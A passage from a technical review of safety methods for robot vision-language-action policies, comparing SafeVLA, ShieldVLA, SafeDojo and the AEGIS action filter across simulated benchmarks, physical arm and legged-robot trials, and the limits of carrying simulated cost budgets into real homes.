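*ShieldVLA* credits the gate with the improvement on both measures. The results are consistent with this for safe success, but the version without a gate already achieves nearly 90% of the cost reduction. Most of that reduction therefore seems to come from the critic and its training signal, both of which a Lagrangian method could also use. The experiment covers one environment, and nobody has repeated it on Safety-CHORES.

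ShieldVLA also performed better when colours and lighting changed. Its Nav cost fell to between 0.77 and 1.17, while SafeVLA's rose to between 2.33 and 3.42. *ShieldVLA* attributes this to the critic becoming more conservative on unfamiliar images, which makes the gate trigger earlier. That can't explain the result for a robot that runs without a critic or a gate. The policy may have learned during training to keep farther from obstacles, but no experiment tests this.

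### SafeDojo: training inside a video model

*SafeDojo* accepts the constrained Markov decision process but argues that methods like SafeVLA must commit violations to learn from them and can't anticipate them. One SafeVLA policy went through 4,282 unsafe episodes in training, whereas SafeDojo used 750 recorded ones for the same group of tasks.

SafeDojo fine-tunes Wan 2.2, a video generator, to predict what the cameras would show after a given series of robot actions. Training then proceeds as follows:

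1. From one starting image and instruction, the policy makes 16 attempts inside the video model, which predicts eight frames for every eight actions.
2. A classifier scores each predicted frame for task success. The average over the attempt is the reward.
3. A small network, the safety head, estimates the probability that each action will touch the obstacle. The average of the 16 highest probabilities is the cost.
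4. The method standardises rewards and costs separately within the group, as in constrained GRPO, and subtracts the cost multiplied by η, its Lagrange multiplier.
5. It raises η if the average cost is above 0.2 and lowers it otherwise.

The cost in step 3 is a surrogate for the cumulative cost in the formal problem. It counts only the 16 worst steps, so an arm that leans on an obstacle for 200 steps has no higher cost than one that does so for 16. This avoids the problem in Safety-CHORES, where one stuck robot can outweigh many separate accidents. But brief contacts add very little to the cost. An attempt with three steps of certain contact and no other risk has a cost of 3/16, or 0.19, which is within the budget. A policy could therefore meet the budget and still touch something in every episode. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting the budget doesn't establish that the original constraint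 holds.

The claim about anticipation needs qualifying, because SafeVLA's cost critic also predicts future cost and neither policy uses a predictive model after training. SafeDojo's safety head doesn't use the predicted frames of the actions it evaluates. When the researchers added those frames on one task, safe success went from 48% to 50%, a difference of one episode. The reduction in unsafe episodes is real, but it matters mainly where no simulator exists, and in this study a simulator supplied all the recorded collisions.

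### Results on SafeLIBERO

SafeDojo's simulation results come from SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that the AEGIS team built from the LIBERO tabletop tasks. A single fixed arm performs 16 tasks, four in each of the Spatial, Goal, Object and Long suites. Level I puts an obstacle near the target object, and Level II puts one in the arm's path. Each task has 50 episodes per level. All the policies below start from OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that *SafeDojo* first trained on collision-free demonstrations. These policies trained only on Level I.

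| Policy | Level I success | Level I safe success | Level II success | Level II safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
| PPO, task reward only | 54.1% | 39.9% | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% | 49.6% |

SafeDojo's lead of 8.25 points in safe success on Level I is too large to be explained by chance in the test episodes. On Level II, the lead is one episode in 800. SafeDojo trained a separate network for each task, while SafeVLA seems to have trained one for each suite. This difference would give SafeDojo an advantage on the tasks it trained for.

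SafeDojo led on Level I mainly because it finished more tasks. Averaged over the per-task results, 72.8% of its episodes were free of collisions, compared with 71.3% of SafeVLA's. On Level II, SafeVLA had slightly more collision-free episodes, 75.9% against 73.8%. The video model seems to have helped the policy learn the tasks better, but there is little evidence that it improved safety.

The table also supports SafeVLA. A rival group applied SafeVLA's method to a different network, robot and simulator, and safe success rose by about six points on both levels. Training on reward alone produced almost no change, so the gain appears to come from the constraint.

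### Sensitivity to the first multiplier

SafeDojo's results on one Spatial task depend heavily on the starting value of η, even though training adjusts it:

| Starting η | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

With 50 episodes per row, neighbouring values may differ by chance, but the drop from 58% to 26% is a real difference between these networks. *SafeDojo* attributes the sensitivity to training with only 20 to 100 policy updates, and the update rule supports this explanation. At the chosen checkpoint, the average cost was 0.101 against a budget of 0.2, so each update lowered η by about 0.005. At that rate, η would take about 40 updates to fall from 0.2 to zero, and a run that started at 0.6 would still be at about 0.4 by then.

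In practice, SafeDojo behaves much like a method with a hand-picked penalty. When the researchers held η at 0.3 throughout, safe success was 46% instead of 48%, again a difference of one episode. They chose a starting value of 0.2, which performed best on a task that is also part of the final evaluation. SafeVLA makes thousands of updates, so its multiplier has far more time to move away from a poor starting value.

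### What the Long suite says about long tasks

Tasks in the Long suite require two placements in a row, such as putting two mugs on two plates. On Level I of this suite, SafeVLA training lowered success from the starting policy's 45% to 38%, and safe success from 34% to 31%. This is the most worrying result in the comparison because the method is meant for long household tasks.

Almost all of the drop comes from the task with the two mugs, where success fell from 62% to 36%. Across the other three tasks, success barely changed and safe success rose from 25% to 29%. A three-point difference in safe success over 200 episodes could also easily be due to chance. On Level II, however, success fell on all four Long tasks, and safe success fell from 24% to 19%. This decline is worth taking seriously because it is consistent, but it is too small for us to be sure it is real.

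It isn't clear that more time would have helped. SafeVLA's episodes on one Long task averaged 584 steps, so they must have been allowed to run past the benchmark's normal limit of 550. A more likely cause is that long tasks produce few successes to learn from, while contact with an obstacle adds a cost whether or not the task succeeds. Cost can then dominate the updates and make the policy hesitant. The starting policy had also been trained on collision-free demonstrations, so it left less room for improvement than SPOC did.

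On the Level I Long tasks, SafeDojo had exactly the same success and safe success as the starting policy. On Safety-CHORES, constrained training made Fetch both safer and slightly more successful, even though Fetch episodes can last 600 steps. But the Long tasks are a small sample of four, and they use an arm bolted to a table, which never has to drive through a doorway or keep track of a chair behind it. The Long results therefore don't show that a budget harms long household tasks, but the improvement on Fetch may not carry over to other long tasks.

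### AEGIS: correcting actions as the robot moves

AEGIS comes from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*. They object that training treats safety as a soft goal, so a robot in an unfamiliar scene is only as safe as its network's ability to generalise. Retraining a large policy is also expensive. AEGIS instead adds a filter between the policy and the arm:

1. A vision-language model looks at the scene and the instruction and names the single most critical obstacle.
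2. An object detector finds this obstacle in the camera image, and depth cameras convert it into a cloud of points in space.
3. The program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the points. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper.
4. At each step, the filter looks for the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies a safety condition, and the arm carries it out.

The condition uses a control barrier function h, here the distance between the two ellipsoids. The filter solves

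minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²  subject to  dh/dt ≥ −10h

where u is the action. The gripper may approach the obstacle, but only at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. At 5 centimetres it may close the gap at up to 50 centimetres per second, and at 1 centimetre at up to 10. As h approaches zero, so does the permitted speed, so the gripper never arrives. If the policy's own action already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. The calculation takes about a third of a millisecond.

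Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the program has identified the right obstacle and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. The second assumption can fail because their processing discards the farthest 20% of the obstacle's points as probable errors. The causes they list for the remaining collisions include discarding points in this way, misidentified obstacles, and contact by parts of the arm that the safety filter doesn't cover.

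### How well the filter works

In their own tests on SafeLIBERO, Hu and colleagues applied AEGIS to π0.5, a policy trained on the original LIBERO tasks. The share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success improved because, without AEGIS, the arm often knocked an obstacle into its own path. On the Long suite, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observe that avoiding an obstacle can push the arm into positions that were rare in training, such as unusual heights, and that the policy then fails to recover.

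Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, re-ran AEGIS with π0.5 while testing their own filter. They gave AEGIS the true identity of each obstacle and used a stricter collision check. Their results broadly agree with the original ones, but those in *SafeDojo* are very different. Each cell below gives the figure without AEGIS, then with it.

| Test | Success | No collision | Safe success |
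|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, π0.5 | 57.8% → 67.5% | 17.1% → 68.9% | not reported |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, π0.5 | 49.1% → 68.1% | 23.1% → 73.0% | 18.3% → 54.4% |
| *SafeDojo* Level I, OpenVLA-OFT | 52.1% → 32.4% | 63.9% → 81.5% | 39.0% → 28.5% |
| *SafeDojo* Level II, OpenVLA-OFT | 52.1% → 33.1% | 70.6% → 88.5% | 43.4% → 30.5% |

In SafeDojo's comparison, AEGIS avoided collisions more often than any other method but completed the fewest tasks. The starting policy probably explains much of this. It was trained on collision-free demonstrations, so it already avoided the obstacle in most episodes and gained less from a filter. It also seems to have performed poorly when the filter pushed the arm off its path. On one Long task, the filtered arm had no collisions in 50 episodes but never finished.

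Some of the gap may come from how SafeDojo ran AEGIS. Its failed Long episodes ended after 500 steps, while other methods were allowed more steps. On a task with a carton of orange juice, turning the filter on lowered the share of collision-free episodes from 64% to 40%, which suggests that the filter was tracking the wrong object or that another part of the arm was hitting the obstacle. The two sets of tests show that a filter's value depends on the policy it is applied to, so SafeDojo's ranking of AEGIS below SafeVLA may not hold for other policies.

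Another weakness is that the filter considers only the next action. With the published settings and commands between −1 and 1, the gripper moves at up to 20 centimetres per second along each axis, so AEGIS does not start to slow a direct approach along one axis until the last 2 centimetres. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, point out that such late corrections can force long detours or leave the arm stuck in front of the obstacle. Their method checks the ten actions that π0.5 plans at a time and corrects the whole plan while the network is still generating it. They report 81.6% success, against 68.1% for AEGIS, with the largest gains on long tasks. However, their method received obstacle positions directly from the simulator, while their AEGIS figures match those Hu and colleagues got using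 camera-based perception, so part of the gain may come from better information about the obstacles.

AEGIS also locates the obstacle only once, at the start. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, imitated this design with a filter given the obstacle's true starting position. Averaged over the four suites, safe success was 63% on Level I and 56% on Level II. When the obstacle moved during the episode, safe success fell to 26%, barely above the 21% with no filter. A version that tracked every object achieved 56%. In a home with children or pets, a filter would need this kind of tracking.

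A stronger filter can prevent more collisions without helping the robot complete more tasks safely. Wilkinson and colleagues' method protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. It had collisions in 8.8% of episodes, compared with 27.0% for AEGIS, but its safe success rate was about the same (52.1% against 54.4%). Some failures occurred when the policy repeatedly reached for an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

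One argument for the Lagrangian approach is that AEGIS guards against only one kind of harm, a collision between the gripper and a named object. SafeVLA's costs also cover a robot getting wedged in a corner and a knife falling because the robot bumped the table. Writing a barrier function for the knife would require a model of how the table shakes. AEGIS also adjusts continuous velocities, whereas SPOC picks one of 20 fixed actions, so a filter for SPOC would have to choose among those actions, as the re-ranking decoders do. Nobody has tested AEGIS on Safety-CHORES.

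The two approaches can also be combined. A policy trained under a budget should need fewer corrections, and a filter could catch some of the collisions that the budget still allows. None of these studies tested SafeVLA and AEGIS together.

### What each method needs to know in advance

Each method depends on information that a home may not provide:

| Method | Needed for training | Needed while the robot works |
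|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | A simulator that detects every violation, and a budget | Cameras and the instruction |
| ShieldVLA | Questions and weights for each environment, a safety label for each episode, a budget and a gate threshold | Cameras and the instruction |
| SafeDojo | 1,500 recorded attempts per suite, half with collisions, labelled step by step, plus a budget and a good starting multiplier | Cameras and the instruction |
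| AEGIS | Nothing beyond the existing policy | The identity, position and shape of the obstacle, from calibrated depth cameras, and a model of how the gripper moves |

ShieldVLA may need more safety information than it appears to. *ShieldVLA* states that, on Safety-CHORES, the only true safety information used in training is one yes-or-no label per episode. The average of such labels cannot exceed 1, so a budget of 2.32 would always be met and β would stay at its minimum. The update to β therefore presumably uses the simulator's count of violations or a cost derived from the image scores.

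The three trained policies need nothing extra while they run, but they cannot check individual actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that run-time shields are also limited, because their guarantees depend on a valid model of the robot's dynamics and on continuous enforcement. In a home, SafeVLA's designers have to foresee the kinds of harm before training, whereas AEGIS has to detect a specific glass on a shelf before the arm reaches it.

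## Trials on physical robots

A cost budget helps a household only if it still limits damage once the robot leaves the simulator. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a physical test of a CMDP-trained policy on a long household task. Figure's robots carry out such tasks in real homes, but the company's trial didn't measure damage. The physical evidence for constrained training comes from tabletop robot arms, a gear-assembling arm, and walking robots.

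### SafeVLA on a two-armed robot

Zhang and colleagues ran a PickUp policy on a platform with two Realman arms, robotic hands and a camera that looks out from the robot's own viewpoint. A policy trained in simulation faces two problems there: real camera images look different from rendered ones, and real hardware moves differently. They took four steps to deal with this:

1. Object poses replace raw images. A pretrained model such as FoundationPose estimates the position and orientation of each object, and the policy works from those numbers. This avoids collecting a large set of real images.
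2. The policy picks actions from a space that both robots share, such as target positions for the hand. A separate controller turns these into motor commands, so small differences between motors matter less.
3. The team tunes the simulator until the simulated robot moves like the real one, for example by adjusting its controller settings and the timing of its actions.
4. The same software estimates poses and computes joint angles in simulation and on the robot, so data processing adds no further differences.

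The first step also limits what the robot can avoid. If the pose estimator misses a glass, the policy has no information about it, and a cup's pose doesn't show whether the cup is full. Judging by the examples, the third step makes the robot's own movements realistic, but it does less to make a stack of plates slide realistically when the hand brushes it.

The policy used in the physical trials probably differed from the network that ran in the simulated houses. That network takes camera images and picks from actions designed for a Stretch robot. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it to poses and a different body.

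Zhang and colleagues report that the robot avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, and conclude that safety constraints learned in simulation "transfer effectively to the physical world". This conclusion is too strong, because they give no number of trials, success rate or cost, and no result on the same arms for a policy trained without the cost limit. Their project page, which has the pitchfork and billiard-ball videos, gives no figures for the physical trials either.

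PickUp was also SafeVLA's safest task in simulation, and it doesn't test navigation, searching or a long task. The trial shows little more than that a policy of this kind can run on real arms. Zhang and colleagues call extensive validation on physical robots "a necessary next step". They chose SPOC partly for its 56% success rate in the real world, which is encouraging for task skills but doesn't measure safety.

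### Counted trials on Franka arms

The best physical data come from *SafeDojo*, which trains its policy inside a video model. The researchers set up five tabletop tasks on Franka arms: putting a bowl on a plate, picking an apple out from several objects, putting bread in a toaster, stacking two blocks, and stacking two blocks with two arms. A box stood in the robot's path in every trial. They ran ten trials of each task with each of seven methods, 350 in total, and counted a trial as a safe success if the robot finished the task without touching the box.

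Adaptation to the real robots used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. All the unsafe examples came from simulation, so collecting them did not require crashing a real arm.

| Method | Successes in 50 trials | Safe successes | Share of successes that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDojo | 38 (76%) | 35 (70%) | 92% |
| WoVR | 33 (66%) | 11 (22%) | 33% |
| WMPO | 26 (52%) | 9 (18%) | 35% |
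| SafeVLA | 20 (40%) | 18 (36%) | 90% |
| PPO, task reward only | 18 (36%) | 7 (14%) | 39% |
| Starting policy | 10 (20%) | 5 (10%) | 50% |
| AEGIS | 9 (18%) | 8 (16%) | 89% |

WoVR and WMPO also train inside a video model, but on task reward alone. WoVR finished nearly as many tasks as SafeDojo, but it touched the box in two thirds of its successes, while SafeDojo touched it in three of its 38. SafeVLA and PPO show the same pattern without a video model. They finished about the same number of tasks, but SafeVLA had 18 safe successes and PPO had seven. If the trials were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. This is the strongest evidence so far that constrained training changes how a real arm behaves.

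The effect was larger than in simulation, where about 83% of SafeVLA's successes on Level I of SafeLIBERO were safe, against 74% for PPO. The position of the box may explain the difference. The researchers placed it directly on the usual path between the object and its goal, where a policy without a safety signal would be likely to hit it.

Nearly the same share of each policy's successes were safe, so SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA comes from finishing more tasks, as it mostly did in simulation. It isn't clear which policy hit the box less often overall, because the appendix gives no collision rate for failed trials.

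*SafeDojo* advises caution because of the small number of trials. The 95% confidence interval for its 70% safe success rate runs from about 56% to 81%. The rates for single tasks are much less certain, since nine safe successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of about 60%. The tasks were also short. SafeDojo's safe success rate was 90% on the first two tasks but only 50% on the two stacking tasks, the only ones that required two placements in a row.

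"Safe" here means only that the robot didn't touch one box. A trial in which the robot cracked the plate or shoved the toaster could still count as a safe success. The trials also didn't test whether the robot stayed within a cost budget, because SafeDojo's limit applies to a cost that a network predicts inside the video model, and nobody measured that cost on the real arms.

Hu and colleagues also tested AEGIS, their filter for correcting a policy's actions, on a Franka arm. They used two tasks, including putting a cup in a bowl, each with two levels of obstacle. The policy was a version of π0.5 already trained on data from the same hardware, so it needed no further training. They report that the policy hit the obstacles without AEGIS and avoided them with it, but they present the results in a video and give no trial counts or rates. SafeDojo's 50 trials are therefore more informative about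 AEGIS, though they used a different starting policy.

### Contact force on a gear-assembly arm

A household arm must limit how hard it presses as well as what it touches. Ding and colleagues trained an arm in simulation to push a gear onto a shaft and turn it until the teeth engaged. Their constraint allowed contact force to exceed 15 newtons in at most 0.2% of time steps. They also varied the controller settings and added noise to the position readings during training, so that the policy would still work on a real arm that differed from the simulated one.

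In 20 physical tests, the constrained policy succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 30% for ordinary PPO. When the shaft was outside the area used in training, the constrained policy still succeeded in about 80% of 20 tests, while PPO never did. In successful trials, the constrained policy's peak force averaged 28.7 newtons, compared with 53.4 for PPO. A version with a momentum term averaged 21.5 newtons.

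That is a large improvement, but the average peak was still nearly twice the 15-newton threshold. The constraint limits how often the force is too high and permits brief spikes, so a high peak doesn't prove that the constraint failed. An average attempt lasts about 11 seconds, and 0.2% of that is roughly two hundredths of a second. Ding and colleagues don't report the violation rate on the real arm, so whether it stayed within the limit is unknown. The force figures also leave out failed trials, where a jammed gear could produce the highest forces.

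They describe their constraints as soft and warn that performance on hardware depends heavily on how closely the simulation matches reality. They plan to add a safety shield.

### Joint limits on walking robots

The one clear case of budgets checked on hardware involves legged robots. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking policies with 11 constraints. Six limited how often something undesirable happened, such as a joint leaving its allowed range, a motor exceeding its torque or speed limit, or the body touching the ground. The other five mostly limited averages, such as the average speed at which a foot slid along the ground.

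One team used a CMDP with a logarithmic barrier for each constraint instead of a Lagrange multiplier. The barrier is a penalty that rises steeply as the cost approaches its limit. The team applied the constraints to a "teacher" policy that had access to the true terrain and friction. A "student" policy then learned to imitate the teacher using only sensor data. The student ran on the real robots, although it had never trained under the constraints itself.

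The constraints carried over anyway. The team recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data while Raibo, a four-legged robot, walked outdoors on a hiking route and a campus route:

| Constraint | Limit | Teacher in simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint velocity | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

A cost of 0.007 means that, on average, 0.7% of the joints were outside their allowed range at any moment. All three costs were well below the limit, although the routes may have been easier than the training terrain.

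On the physical robot, the team checked only the three constraints that its sensors could measure directly. These didn't include body contact, the closest of the 11 constraints to a household collision. *CaT* (2024) trains walking robots by giving each violation a chance of ending the episode, and it has a similar gap. Its policy crossed an obstacle course on a real robot, but its comparison of torque violations comes from simulation.

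Joint limits are also easy to transfer from simulation because they concern the robot's own body, which engineers can measure and model and which stays the same from one place to the next. A household robot's limits would mostly concern furniture and glassware, which vary from home to home. Raibo's results show that a constraint learned in simulation can hold on a real robot, but they are little evidence of whether a limit on broken glasses would.

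### Why a simulated budget may not hold in a home

A CMDP budget applies to a particular set of transition probabilities, and in SafeVLA's case these belong to AI2-THOR. Suppose that each step has a probability of at most ε of going differently in a real home. After t steps, the real episode has departed from the simulated one with a probability of at most about tε, and from then on their costs can differ by up to 1 per step. Over T steps, the average cost can therefore change by as much as

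εT² / 2

For a 600-step fetch and an ε of one in a thousand, the worst case is a change of 180 violations. To guarantee a change of less than one violation, ε would have to be below about one in 180,000. Most differences between a simulator and a home will add far fewer violations than the worst case, but meeting a budget of 2.32 in simulation doesn't by itself rule out a much higher cost in a kitchen.

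The simulated tests with altered conditions give a more realistic idea of the effect of moving from simulation to a real home. Changing the houses' appearance alone pushed SafeVLA over its cost budget on ObjNav, and miscalibrated motors raised its cost on Fetch by 30%. A robot in a real home would face both changes at once, along with different friction, weights and surfaces.

The simulator can also leave out a hazard. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026) describes robot grippers that had to handle a component without tearing or crushing its handles. In simulation, limiting horizontal movement to 2 centimetres kept the force below 30 newtons, but the simulated gripper lacked the coupler, a part of the real one. The researchers tightened the limit to 1.5 and then 1 centimetre, trained for another 200,000 steps each time, and report that this prevented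 mechanical damage on the real robot.

In *Dex-One2Many* (2026), a coupler was also a problem because the robotic hand could come loose from its arm if the coupler touched the table. The simulated training hadn't included this risk. The researchers didn't change the policy, but added a minimum distance between the hand and the table to the program that converts the policy's commands into joint movements.

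Both fixes worked because engineers knew which part was at risk. A tighter cost limit gives some protection against general inaccuracy in the simulator, so a developer who wants SafeVLA to stay under 20% of FLaRe's cost in a home could train it to 10%. A tighter limit can't protect against a harm that has no cost in the simulator.

### Counting violations without a simulator

Checking the budget in a home requires counting violations, but SafeVLA's tests rely on information that a simulator provides automatically. The right-hand column below is an estimate of what a real robot would need instead.

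| Hazard | What the simulator uses | What a real robot would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | Collisions, and the numbers of reachable and unreachable points nearby | A map and bump sensors |
| Blind spot | The identity of the object hit, and a list of objects seen recently | Touch sensing over the whole body and reliable object recognition |
| Fragile collection | The position of every movable object, and which ones changed | Cameras that cover the objects before and after |
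| Critical point | How each object responds to a small test push | A way to judge stability from images |
| Dangerous equipment | A list of hazardous objects, contact, and changes of status | Recognition of each hazard, and touch sensing |

Corners are the easiest hazards to measure, and a robot could probably count them fairly well. It would probably miss some of the hazards that matter most to a household, which are much harder to measure.

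Missed violations make a robot look safer than it is. If the robot detects only half of its violations and reports an average cost of 2.32, the true average is 4.64. Continuing to train on the incomplete count would be worse, because λ would respond only to detected violations. Training could then lower the measured cost by shifting accidents to places the robot's sensors don't cover.

Measuring rare hazards takes a lot of data, even if every occurrence is detected. To show with 95% confidence that a robot touches dangerous equipment in fewer than one episode in 250, a tester would need about 750 episodes with no such contact. At ten episodes a day, that would take two and a half months in one home.

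Kim, Park and colleagues' survey of long manipulation tasks lists safety evidence for the move from simulation to reality as a direction for future research. A useful first study could run SafeVLA and FLaRe on the same mobile robot in a few furnished rooms with cheap breakable objects, photograph the rooms before and after each fetch, and have people score the photographs without knowing which policy was running. It wouldn't need to cover every rare hazard. In simulation, FLaRe's cost on Fetch was about five times SafeVLA's. If even half that difference carried over to real rooms, a few dozen fetches with each policy might be enough to detect it.
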